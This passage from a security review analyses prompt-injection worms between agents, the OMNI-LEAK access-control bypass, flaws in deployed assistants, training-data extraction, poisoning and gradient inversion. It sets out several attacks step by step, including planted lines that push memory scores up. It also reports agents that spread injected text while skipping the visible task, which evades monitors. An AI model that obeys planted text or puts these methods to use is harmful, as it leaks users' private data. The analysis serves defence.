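|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 33% | 47% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 22% | 31.5% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 16% | 23.3% | 1.4 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 13% | 24.2% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 11% | 21.4% | 1.9 |

Lee and Tiwari give only percentages for the three larger towns, so the turn counts here are calculated from those. They conclude that infection becomes more efficient in larger populations because it takes fewer turns relative to the number of agents. But doubling the population adds only one turn to the minimum, so even the fastest possible infection would look more efficient by this measure in a larger town. Relative to the minimum, the infection was slower in the two largest towns.

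Random pairing explains some of the delay, since two infected agents that meet have nobody to infect. If every conversation between an infected and a healthy agent passes on the text, the average time to infect a town of ten, over all possible pairings, is 4.66 turns. The reported figure was 4.7, so nearly all such conversations in a town of that size seem to have passed it on.

For larger towns, the expected number of new infections in a turn is roughly

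i × (N − i) / (N − 1)

where i is the number already infected. Growth is close to doubling at first and slows once most conversations are between infected agents. Starting from one infected agent among 50, this gives about 47 after seven turns and nearly 50 after eight. The reported 10.7 turns suggest that some conversations did not pass on the text, although a few unlucky runs could have the same effect.

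Characters in a simulation don't normally carry out user requests, so Lee and Tiwari had the planted text override the agents' system instructions directly. This made infection easier, so the speeds apply to a population that is already highly susceptible.

Even in this town, the infection depended on manipulating how memories were scored. Before each conversation, an agent retrieved the three memories with the highest combined scores for relevance, recency and importance, with a language model rating importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o initially gave the infectious text an average importance of 1.94, so other memories soon displaced it and the infection died out after three turns. Lee and Tiwari then added a line asking any model that rated the memory to give it the top mark. This raised the average rating from 1.94 to 10.00 for GPT-4o and from 1.00 to 9.84 for GPT-3.5.

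The added line is a second injection, aimed at the model that rates memories instead of the one that holds conversations. The line also raises the memory's recency score, because each retrieval resets the time since the memory was last used and so makes the next retrieval more likely.

### Results on newer models

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *AgentWorm*. They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal-agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent reads a set of instruction files whenever it starts. The worm gets the agent to write the planted text into one of those files, and the agent then treats the text as part of its configuration.

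An attack counted as a success if it got into the file, ran a harmful task after a restart, and passed itself on in a later routine conversation. Across 2,250 trials, 63% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 84% for Minimax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% each for GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Infected agents could make up to three attempts on each victim, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. With only one attempt, the rates ranged from 22% to 62%.

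Kimi-K2.5 agents sometimes spread the injected text without running the harmful task. They wrote the text into their files in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the task in only 48%. Some agents therefore carried the text without doing what a monitor would be most likely to notice. In the 90 trials that tested whether the text stayed in the file, no agent removed it during five restarts.

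How the instruction was passed on made a large difference over longer chains of agents. Zhang and colleagues followed infections for up to five hops, where a hop is a step from one agent to the next. Each hop succeeded 96% of the time when agents recommended a malicious add-on, 86% when they shared a link to a web page, and 74% when the model had to retype the text. If the hops are independent, about 82% of chains using add-ons would complete all five, compared with 47% using links and 22% using retyped text.

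Retyping was less reliable because the wording changed on the way, so a coordinator's order could end up as a colleague's suggestion. Zha and Wang used language models to find texts that survive summarising and paraphrasing, and report that these kept more of their effect. They also infected chains of three agents that crossed between different frameworks. Both models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but Zha and Wang do not give the number of attempts.

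Zhang and colleagues use their success rates to project an epidemic. If an infected agent meets k new agents per cycle and infects each with probability s, it causes k × s new infections per cycle at the start of the outbreak. With five contacts per cycle, an infected agent would cause 4.2 new infections for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. Agents stay infectious until someone cleans them up, and the main projection assumes that 5% of infected agents are cleaned up per cycle. At that rate, the outbreak would shrink only if the success rate fell below about 1%. The five contacts are an assumption, and agents that mostly talk to their owners would have fewer.

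A growth figure measured on one type of agent can also make a mixed system look safer than it is. Suppose a system has two types, and each infected agent infects on average 0.6 agents of its own type and 0.5 of the other before someone cleans it up. Neither type could sustain an outbreak alone, but together each infected agent causes an average of 1.1 new infections. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar example with a combined growth factor of 1.092.

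None of the five models in *AgentWorm* comes from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the evidence on those companies' recent models is more limited. *Mind Viruses* (2026) includes transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on a self-copying instruction from its own configuration file, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to save one that another agent had sent. Both models described the text as a worm. The transcripts show that these models can recognise such text, but not how often they do.

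*Bad Memory* (2026) tested injections planted in an agent's memory files, though an attack did not have to spread to another agent to count as a success. The average success rate was 18.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 22.5% for GPT-5.2 and 41.6% for GPT-5.5. All the successes against Opus 4.7 came from three of the twelve test conditions, where the rates were 70% or 80%, and each condition had only ten trials. Opus 4.7 also had the highest persistence rate, 93.3%. In one transcript it warned the user about the planted rule and did not follow it, but the rule would still be in the file for the next agent to read.

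These results make it likely that self-copying text still works against many models in use, especially when it can get into memory or an add-on. They don't support applying the speeds of spread from Lee and Tiwari's town to the newest models, which follow planted instructions much less often.

### Why averaged weights do not carry the text

All these attacks need one model's output to become another model's input, which doesn't happen in a federation that shares only updates. Even if planted text infected every agent one participant runs, the participant's next update would not change, because the participant trains on its dataset and not on its agents' messages.

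That changes if the participant adds its agents' conversations to its training data. The planted text then becomes training examples, and the model may become slightly more likely to produce or obey similar text. In a federation of ten equal participants, averaging would reduce the resulting change in each weight to a tenth. Some effect could still reach the other participants, but this would be poisoning, because the effect would spread through training whether or not any model obeyed the copying instruction.

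Matsuoka similarly distinguishes between a backdoor in a model's weights, an instruction stored in memory or configuration files, and an injection that lasts only for the current task. The distinction matters for cleanup because replacing the model leaves instructions in memory files intact, and deleting those files does not remove a backdoor from the weights. An organisation that finds a planted rule in one agent's memory should check the memory of every agent that exchanged messages with it, but the discovery alone is no reason to retrain the shared model.

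## Leakage from the data agents can reach

An agent can leak data that its model never saw in training, because it can retrieve that data while working. In Lee and Tiwari's data theft tests, one agent read the records and another sent them out. The usual safeguard is access control, which limits each user to the records they are allowed to see. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted instruction could bypass this safeguard.

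### How OMNI-LEAK gets past access control

Naik and colleagues built an office assistant with three agents. An orchestrator takes requests from staff, a database agent turns questions into SQL queries, and a notification agent writes and sends emails. The database has a public table listing each employee's department and a private table listing their Social Security numbers.

The database agent has the same rights as the person asking. When an ordinary employee uses the assistant, the agent can't open the private table or even find out that it exists. Direct injection by that employee therefore fails however well he words it. The attack works by waiting for someone with more rights:

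1. The attacker puts an instruction into a text field in the public table. In the tests this was the name of a department.
2. A privileged user, such as a personnel manager, asks a harmless question about which department somebody works in. The planted text comes back with the query results.
3. The database agent follows the text and queries the private table. The database permits this because the manager has the right to see that table.
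4. The agent gives the orchestrator the Social Security numbers, together with an instruction to send them to a certain email address.
5. The orchestrator passes the numbers and the address to the notification agent, which emails them to the attacker.

The access control worked as intended. It verified that the query came from a manager's account, but it could not check who had written the sentence that led to the query, which makes the database agent a confused deputy.

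The fourth step is the hardest to arrange because the database agent has no information about the notification agent. The planted text has to make the database agent write an answer that leads the orchestrator to send an email.

Naik and colleagues do not specify how the attacker gets the text into the table. They suggest the attacker could be a junior employee who is allowed to add records, or a customer whose complaint goes into the database automatically. The customer would not need an account on the assistant.

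### How often the attack worked

The researchers tested five models and wrote ten planted texts. Some presented the theft as a condition for continuing, some as company policy and some as a required answer format, and one combined these approaches. Each text had an explicit version, which named the private table and its columns, and an implicit version for an attacker who doesn't know those names. The researchers used three databases, with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table. For every combination, a simulated user asked each of five harmless questions ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model (10 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 10).

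A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The main measure is the expected number of queries per leak:

E = total runs ÷ runs with a leak, rounded up

The table gives this number for the small, medium and large databases, in that order.

| Model | Explicit version | Implicit version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
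| gpt-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, no leaks, no leaks | no leaks |
| claude-sonnet-4 | no leaks | no leaks |

For gpt-4.1-mini with the large database and implicit attacks, Naik and colleagues report a figure of 9 in one place and 13 in two others. With either figure, database size made no consistent difference to how often leaks occurred. Leaks from larger databases did more damage, since each one exposed the whole column of 5, 20 or 100 numbers. Hiding the table names helped somewhat with gpt-4.1, which then needed two to three times as many queries, but hardly helped with gemini-2.5-flash on the two smaller databases.

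These are averages over all ten texts, and a real attacker would try to use the best one. Against gpt-4.1 with the large database, the average implicit attack needed 56 queries, but the text that combined several approaches needed only 10, a figure based on just 50 runs.

The attacks also made the agents' answers less accurate. With the large database, gpt-4.1 answered 92% of the harmless questions correctly without planted text and 61.6% with explicit planted text. Only about one query in 18 leaked anything, so staff would probably see several strange answers for every leak, though they might not investigate them.

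Naik and colleagues illustrate how a low leak rate can still be dangerous with a company of 100 people and a model that leaks once in 500 queries. If each person makes one exposed query a day, the company can expect 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 leaks a day, or one every five days. The chance of at least one leak in the first five days is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An exposed query is one from a privileged user that happens to bring up the planted text. Few companies would have 100 of these a day. Suppose ten of the 100 employees are allowed to see the private table, and one in five of their questions brings up the planted text. That makes two exposed queries a day, and the average wait rises to 250 days. At gpt-4.1's rate of one in 56, the average wait would be 28 days.

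The rate of one in 500 matches o4-mini's result in a single condition. Over all its runs, o4-mini leaked once in 3,000. Claude-sonnet-4 had no leaks in 3,000 runs, but its true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000 if the runs are treated as independent. At that rate, the company with 100 exposed queries a day would have a leak about every ten days.

### The same model in a different system

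The model claude-sonnet-4 lost its perfect score when the attacker's goal changed. Naik and colleagues also tested systems without a notification agent, using planted instructions to copy the private numbers into the public table. An attacker who can read that table can get the numbers without an email. With explicit attacks, claude-sonnet-4 leaked once in 9 to 12 queries under an orchestrator and once in 10 to 15 when the database agent worked alone. With implicit attacks, it leaked once in 78 to 500 queries under an orchestrator and never when the database agent worked alone.

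The attacks were worded almost the same as before. In the email version, the model's logs show that it dismissed the planted text as a malicious injection. In the copying version, it described the text as a message blocking its work and looked for a way to continue. The researchers suspect that safety training against phishing had made the model wary of unknown email addresses, but they did not test this.

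Leakage also depended on which model had which role. When claude-sonnet-4 was the orchestrator and gpt-4.1-mini ran the agents under it, a leak took between 6 and 16 queries. With the roles reversed, four of the six conditions produced no leaks, and the other two took 84 and 250 queries. According to Naik and colleagues, gpt-4.1-mini reworded the planted instruction when it reported to the orchestrator, which hid the instruction's purpose, so the stronger model never saw the original text that it might have recognised as an attack.

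In this test, the first model to read the untrusted text mattered more than the orchestrator. This is relevant to developers who might try to save money by using an expensive model as the orchestrator and cheap ones for routine database work.

Testing one agent alone can also be misleading. In the copying version with implicit attacks, gpt-4.1 leaked once every 167 to 250 queries as a lone database agent, but once every 42 to 63 under an orchestrator. For gemini-2.5-flash, adding the orchestrator made leaks slightly rarer.

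### Newer models

All five models date from 2025, and more recent ones generally resist planted instructions better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

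In most of the contest's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. This strict standard is relevant to data theft, because an owner who gets a normal answer has little reason to read the logs. However, the contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker often lacks. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the contestants were not running out of attacks that worked.

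*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests the newest models by adding attacks to realistic office tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. Older models did much worse, with rates of 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The margins of error for the best models are wide, at 2.2 percentage points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4.2 for Claude Fable 5.2.

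These figures depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Fable 5.2's 10.0% is ten times the rate Anthropic reported for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The newer model is unlikely to be ten times weaker. PromptArmor built its benchmark from attack methods its researchers found in real products, and argues that older benchmarks rely on methods that no longer work on the best models.

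Failure rates also depend on the kind of injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests but on 3.77% of indirect ones. OMNI-LEAK uses indirect injection, which is the kind that access control does least to prevent.

None of these rates can be converted into queries per leak. The contest and FrontierBreach include other harms, such as sabotage and ransomware, and the contest tested agents one at a time. Models have improved since 2025, but a system gets the full benefit only if every agent that reads outside text runs on one of the better models.

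### Flaws in deployed products

Researchers have found similar leaks in products that companies already use. The best-known is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's work email and documents to answer questions. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an attacker with no account on the system could steal data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything.

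EchoLeak sent the data out through a web address. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, explains that attacks of this type make the assistant fetch private data and put them into the address of a link. Any request for that address then delivers the data to the attacker's server. Somebody has to click an ordinary link, but a program that displays an image from the web normally requests it automatically. EchoLeak also got past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions and a filter that removed links.

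Researchers at the security company Aim Labs, who found the flaw, told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the patch in May. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it against real victims, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

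A case in ServiceNow, a platform companies use for support tickets and other internal work, is closer to OMNI-LEAK because it involved several agents. The security company AppOmni tested the platform with a user who could create tickets but not read other people's, and who wrote an instruction in the description of his own ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent read the instruction but couldn't carry it out alone. The platform found a second agent that could read and change records. That agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where he could read them.

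This was possible because, by default, the language model supported searches for other agents, the platform grouped agents in the same channel into one team, and newly published agents were visible to the rest of their team. The agents also ran with the administrator's rights, not those of the person who had written the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

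In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records outside the company. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni's Aaron Costello agreed in part. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. Customers who never reviewed those settings would be equally exposed whether or not the behaviour counts as a bug.

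Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on the Grok assistant that could steal a user's full chat history. The attacker publishes a web page containing encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts the instructions in its own computing environment and follows them. It then sends the user's data to an address the attacker controls. A filter that scans the page beforehand finds only encrypted text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok still had the flaw in August, although its developer had known about it since June.

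PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a comparable problem in Atlassian's assistant, Rovo. Rovo sent tickets and internal documents from a company's Atlassian account to an attacker's server, where they appeared in the log. The user did not have to click anything, and the attack bypassed the settings that let an organisation restrict Rovo's web searches.

In all four cases, the published evidence comes from researchers who attacked the products to test them, so it shows that theft was possible, not that criminals stole anything. However, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for this method. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes hidden instructions that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. Those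 instructions tried to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, which bring in money directly, while stolen records must first be sold.

The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A successful attack may look like an ordinary email or web request from an authorised account, and the user may receive a normal answer.

### Limiting what agents can reach

Better models reduce the risk but do not remove it. Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts, but still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. If all the attempts had been equally good, 6,000 failures would suggest a success rate below about one in 2,000, but that estimate may not hold for an attacker more skilled than the people who tried.

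The alternative is to design the system so that an agent that follows a planted instruction can't do much harm. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

When a system has several agents, the rule has to apply to the whole group. In the recruiter's office, the database agent has the first two capabilities and the email agent has the third. Each agent would pass the test alone, but the orchestrator connects them, so together they have all three. OMNI-LEAK's database and notification agents divide the capabilities in the same way.

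Private data are often the easiest of the three to restrict. Finding out which department Mark works in doesn't require Social Security numbers, even if the manager who asks may see them. If the database agent started every task with access only to the public table, and the manager had to approve anything more, there would be no private data for the planted text to extract. A stricter system could reduce an agent's rights as soon as it reads something by a less privileged author. In the ServiceNow case, the agents would then have had only the rights of the user who wrote the ticket, and that user could not open the confidential ticket.

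Agents also tend to send each other more information than they need. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five older models in 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business, and looked for private details that the task did not require. These details appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs and in messages between agents in 68.8%. A single agent doing the same work put them in its final answer more often, in 43.2% of runs. In one healthcare system in the study, a scheduling agent confirmed an appointment to the user without private details but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

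Checking only the final answers would have missed about three in five of the runs with a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues use a strict definition, under which an unnecessary detail counts as leaked even if it only reaches another agent in the same organisation. Nobody has stolen the data at that point, but a planted instruction might reach any extra copy through an agent that has no access to the database. When the agents belong to different organisations, the message itself takes the data outside. The defences the researchers tested did not both keep internal messages private and let the agents finish their tasks.

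### Limiting the ways out

The attacker in OMNI-LEAK used an address from a public email service. A program that let the notification agent write only to company addresses would have blocked the email, regardless of the models' output. An assistant can similarly block images and links from unknown websites, which closes the route EchoLeak used.

Such lists are harder to write when an agent has to deal with outsiders. The recruiter's email agent must be able to write to applicants, and one of them may be the attacker. An ordinary program could take each recipient from the applicant's record and allow only that applicant's details in the message, so the attacker could receive his own phone number but nobody else's. The agent would then need a person's help to send an unusual but legitimate message, such as a reference to another employer.

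Data can also leak through a channel inside the organisation. In the ServiceNow case, the data went into a ticket that the attacker could already open, and in OMNI-LEAK, claude-sonnet-4 copied data into a public table. A rule about external email would have missed both leaks. The database agent in OMNI-LEAK only needed to read records to answer questions, so a read-only connection would have prevented the copying. For agents that do need to write, the risk depends on who can read the place they write to.

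AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that changes records unless the job requires both. It also recommends a supervised mode, in which a person approves each sensitive action. AppOmni sells software that monitors agents, but these two measures are settings in ServiceNow's own platform. AppOmni acknowledges that separate teams don't remove the risk, since a misled agent can still misuse its own team's capabilities.

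Approval works only if the person can see what the agent is about to do. In the ServiceNow attack, an administrator who saw a general request to update a ticket might well have approved it. They would have been more likely to notice the theft if the request had shown the text to be added and the name of the user who could read it. People who approve dozens of routine actions a day may stop reading the requests, so approval is most useful for the few actions that move private data to a new reader.

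## Leakage from a jointly trained model

OMNI-LEAK needs agents with a live connection to the records it steals. A model trained on those records can leak them later without a connection, because its weights may have stored some of the text. In Lee and colleagues' military leakage scenario, a participant searches its copy of the shared model for the other participants' data. Researchers have since tried this on court records.

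### How a model memorises text

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next token in the training text more probable. Suppose a court's records contain the words "the plaintiff, born on 3 May 1961". At first the model spreads probability over thousands of dates, and each pass over the record shifts a little more to 3 May 1961. If many records use the same words before different dates, these shifts largely cancel out, and the model learns only that a date belongs there. If the preceding words are distinctive, or the record appears many times, the model may put most of the probability on that one date. It has then memorised the date, and anyone who types the preceding words is likely to get it back.

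Partial memorisation can be enough, because an attacker can ask for many answers to the same prompt. If the model produces the date with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in k answers is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 2% and 15 answers, that is 26%.

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the first part of a training text, called the prefix, and comparing its continuation with the original. A participant in a federation can't run this test on the other participants' texts because it doesn't have them. But courts or hospitals often use the same set phrases, so prefixes from the participant's own texts may also lead the model to reproduce parts of the others' texts.

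### Searching the shared model for another court's data

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, built an attack on these shared phrases. They simulated a federation of five participants that fine-tuned models on Chinese legal texts for ten rounds, using LoRA. The attacker is "semi-honest": it sends normal updates and only studies the model it receives. The attack has three steps:

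1. The attacker finds every personal detail in its own records and copies the 50 tokens before it. This gives 71,006 prefixes.
2. It feeds each prefix to the shared model 15 times and lets the model write up to ten tokens each time.
3. It collects the outputs, some of which may begin with a detail from another participant's records.

To score the attack, the researchers chose one participant as the victim and listed 8,870 personal details that appeared in its data but not in the attacker's. An output counted only if it began with one of these details, exactly as written. They used two measures:

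coverage = victim's details recovered ÷ 8,870

efficiency = victim's details recovered ÷ number of queries

With Qwen1-8B, the attacker made 1,065,090 queries (71,006 × 15) and recovered 2,034 details. Coverage was 22.9% and efficiency was 0.19%, or about one new detail per 524 queries. Coverage for the other four models ranged from 19.7% to 30.7%.

The researchers then added every shorter version of each prefix, such as its last ten tokens or its last two. This produced 3,013,161 prefixes and about 45.2 million queries, which recovered 4,985 details, for a coverage of 56.2%. The extra 44 million queries found 2,951 more details, about one per 15,000 queries.

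To reach the highest published figure, 56.6%, the attacker also fine-tuned its own copy of the model on common prefixes, each paired with a personal detail picked at random from its own records. With the smaller set of prefixes, this raised Qwen1-8B's coverage from 22.9% to 28.3% but slightly lowered Baichuan2-7B's. Random pairs can't teach a model which detail follows which phrase, so this training can only make it more likely to answer with some kind of personal detail.

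A participant that runs its own copy of the model can make millions of queries without much difficulty. Hu and colleagues completed most of their sampling experiments within 200 hours on one graphics card. Sorting the results would be harder, because the attacker would have over a million short outputs and no list of true details to check them against. The attacker also couldn't tell from an output which participant a name came from or whose birthday it contained.

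The attack recovered names, birthdays and addresses most often. It recovered no medication records, partly because these are long passages of free text that a model would have to reproduce exactly.

### How much of the leak came from joint training

A model might produce a victim's details without having learned them from the victim. To check for this, Hu and colleagues ran the same attack on two of the models before any fine-tuning. The table shows how many of the victim's details each version produced.

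| Model and prefixes | Both versions | Only before fine-tuning | Only after fine-tuning | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1-8B, smaller set | 1,801 | 518 | 682 | 2,319 | 2,483 |
| Qwen1-8B, larger set | 4,611 | 308 | 554 | 4,919 | 5,165 |
| Baichuan2-7B, smaller set | 2,161 | 405 | 407 | 2,566 | 2,568 |

The totals for Qwen1-8B differ from the 2,034 and 4,985 in the main results, while the total for Baichuan2-7B matches. In every row, the model that had never seen the federation's data also produced most of the details. The share was 73% for Qwen1-8B with the smaller set, 89% with the larger set and 84% for Baichuan2-7B.

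Hu and colleagues argue that the details found only after fine-tuning, such as the 682 in the first row, confirm that the model memorised them during joint training. But the outputs are random samples, so two runs of the same unchanged model would also differ. If each run has an even chance of producing a name, that name will appear in only one of two runs half the time.

A fairer test compares the details found only after fine-tuning with those found only before it. For Baichuan2-7B the numbers are 407 and 405, as one would expect if fine-tuning had made no difference. For Qwen1-8B, fine-tuning gave a net gain of 164 details with the smaller set and 246 with the larger one. Those gains are probably too large to be due to chance, but they are only 1.8% and 2.8% of the victim's details. The net gain could understate memorisation if fine-tuning also made the model's guesses less varied. It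 could also overstate memorisation, since a model that has learned the style of court writing will make better guesses.

The researchers attribute the overlap to the court documents being public, since many of them were probably in the models' original training data. Chance could also account for some of it. Sixty years contain only about 22,000 dates, so a model that generates many thousands of birthdays will match many real ones. The same applies to common names.

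Hu and colleagues repeated the attack on OLMo2-7B and Llama-2-7B, which they describe as not having been trained on Chinese legal documents. After one round of federated fine-tuning, coverage was 23.0% for OLMo2-7B and 26.4% for Llama-2-7B, and they conclude that earlier exposure doesn't fully explain their findings. However, they report no results for these two models before fine-tuning, a control they used for Qwen1-8B and Baichuan2-7B. The test also doesn't rule out guessing, because one round may be enough to teach a model what Chinese names and dates look like in a judgment. Coverage for these two models after one round was about as high as for the Chinese models after ten, which would be surprising if the attack mainly measured memorisation.

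Hu and colleagues also replaced the labelled personal details in the training data with asterisks, fine-tuned Qwen1-8B again and repeated the attack, which recovered 2,017 details instead of 2,034. They treat the masking as a defence that barely helped, and blame earlier exposure and details that the labelling had missed. The result also serves as a second control. Hiding most of the details during fine-tuning made almost no difference, so fine-tuning can't have been the source of many of the recovered details.

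There is better evidence that federated models memorise some of their training data. In a preliminary experiment, Hu and colleagues gave models prefixes from the participants' training texts. The federated models' continuations were closer to the originals than those of untuned models, but not as close as those of models trained on pooled data. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation also occurs between participants, but less than within a single participant's data. The amount depends on the prefix length, the sampling method and the federated algorithm.

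Some leakage between participants is therefore likely, but the 23% and 56% figures mostly measure what an attacker could have got from a public model without joining the federation.

### Poisoning a model so that it leaks more

A participant who tampers with the training data may do better. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested this outside federated learning, in a setting where a company collects questions and answers from many users in one place and fine-tunes a model on them. The attacker is one of the users and tries to recover the questions that others contributed. He can only query the finished model and never sees its weights.

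The attacker contributes some ordinary questions with their answers. For each one, he adds a second example in which the user asks for a question on a certain topic and the answer is that same question. These second examples train the model to produce questions as well as answer them, and the attacker hopes it will also reproduce questions that other people contributed. After training, he asks the model for questions on each of a list of topics, concentrating on those where its answers differ most from what another model would write.

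Furukawa and Oprea added 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones. The table shows what percentage of other users' questions the attacker recovered almost word for word, for a set of mathematics questions and a mixed set of mathematics and programming questions.

| Model | Mathematics: before fine-tuning | No poisoning | 50 poisoned examples | Mixed: before fine-tuning | No poisoning | 50 poisoned examples |
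|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 1.84 | 4.55 | 0.34 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 2.31 | 2.79 | 0.00 | 1.90 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04 | 2.38 | 8.84 | 0.26 | 1.84 | 2.28 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.46 | 1.85 | 3.15 | 0.26 | 1.21 | 5.97 |

Poisoning raised the share of mathematics questions recovered from Qwen2.5-14B from 2.38% to 8.84%, or from 120 questions to about 445. The effect was much smaller in some other cases, and Qwen2.5-7B leaked slightly less of the mixed set after poisoning.

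This is stronger evidence than the court experiment, because the models recovered almost nothing before fine-tuning. Some matches may still be imitation rather than copying, since a model that has learned to write questions in the dataset's style may come close to a few by chance. Chance can't explain every match, though, because one recovered programming exercise ran to well over a hundred words and reproduced the original's worked example, including its list of product names.

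The attacker doesn't need more poisoned examples for a larger dataset. With 100 poisoned examples, Qwen2.5-7B leaked between 6.5% and 7.5% of the mathematics questions whether the dataset held 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Leakage rose to 19.3% when the attacker asked for an average of 1,000 questions per topic instead of 100.

Filters caught few of the poisoned examples, which look like normal requests and normal mathematics. Furukawa and Oprea tried three programs that detect unusual text and a language model acting as judge. They scored each filter by

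F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged examples that really were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flagged. A perfect filter scores 1. The best one scored 0.378, with a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%. It would remove about 39 of 100 poisoned examples, and the 61 left would still outnumber the 50 that were enough for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers had also set the three detectors to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison, which a real company wouldn't know.

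Filtering would be even harder in a federation, because the aggregator never sees the training texts and a dishonest participant won't filter its own. However, Hu and colleagues' preliminary experiment suggests that federated training leads to less memorisation than training on pooled data, so the same 50 examples might have less effect.

### When a prompt ends up in the weights

Furukawa and Oprea also tested an attacker who can only chat with the company's assistant, so he can't write the answers in his examples. The company keeps the conversations for later training. He asks the assistant for a question on a topic, then asks it that question in a new conversation. The two conversations form the same kind of pair as before, but the assistant has written both the question and the solution.

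With about 100 poisoned examples, this raised the recovery rate for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics from 2.38% to 3.49%. An attacker who wrote the examples himself reached 8.44%. The rate rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but often only slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it rose from 2.31% to 2.50% on mathematics and from 1.90% to 2.14% on the mixed set. The researchers suggest that the assistant's questions may be repetitive or unlike those in the rest of the dataset.

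Here typing a prompt does change what a model later reveals to other people, as Lee and colleagues feared, but only because the company trains on its conversations. This is poisoning carried out through prompts rather than prompt injection, because nobody's instructions are overridden. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks for a mathematics question, which the assistant is supposed to provide. An injection could serve the same purpose if, for example, hidden text in a document made somebody else's assistant hold such conversations and the company then trained on them.

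Hu and colleagues' attack is not prompt injection either, because its extraction queries contain no instructions. The closest case is the final step of Furukawa and Oprea's attack, when the attacker asks the finished model for questions. This step would be direct injection if the company had told the model not to reveal its training data and the request got around that rule, but the experiments included no such rule.

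### Reading data out of the updates

A dishonest aggregator can work from the updates instead, and it also chooses the starting model that everyone trains. Two attacks from 2026 exploit this with some simple calculus. Consider one unit of a neural network that multiplies an input x by weights w and adds a bias b. If the unit is active, the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights and the bias, are

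gradient for w = d × x

gradient for b = d

where d depends on how wrong the model's answer was. Dividing the first by the second gives x, the input itself. For example, if the input is (0.2, −0.5) and d is 3, the gradients are (0.6, −1.5) and 3, and division returns (0.2, −0.5). The aggregator then looks up which tokens have those embeddings.

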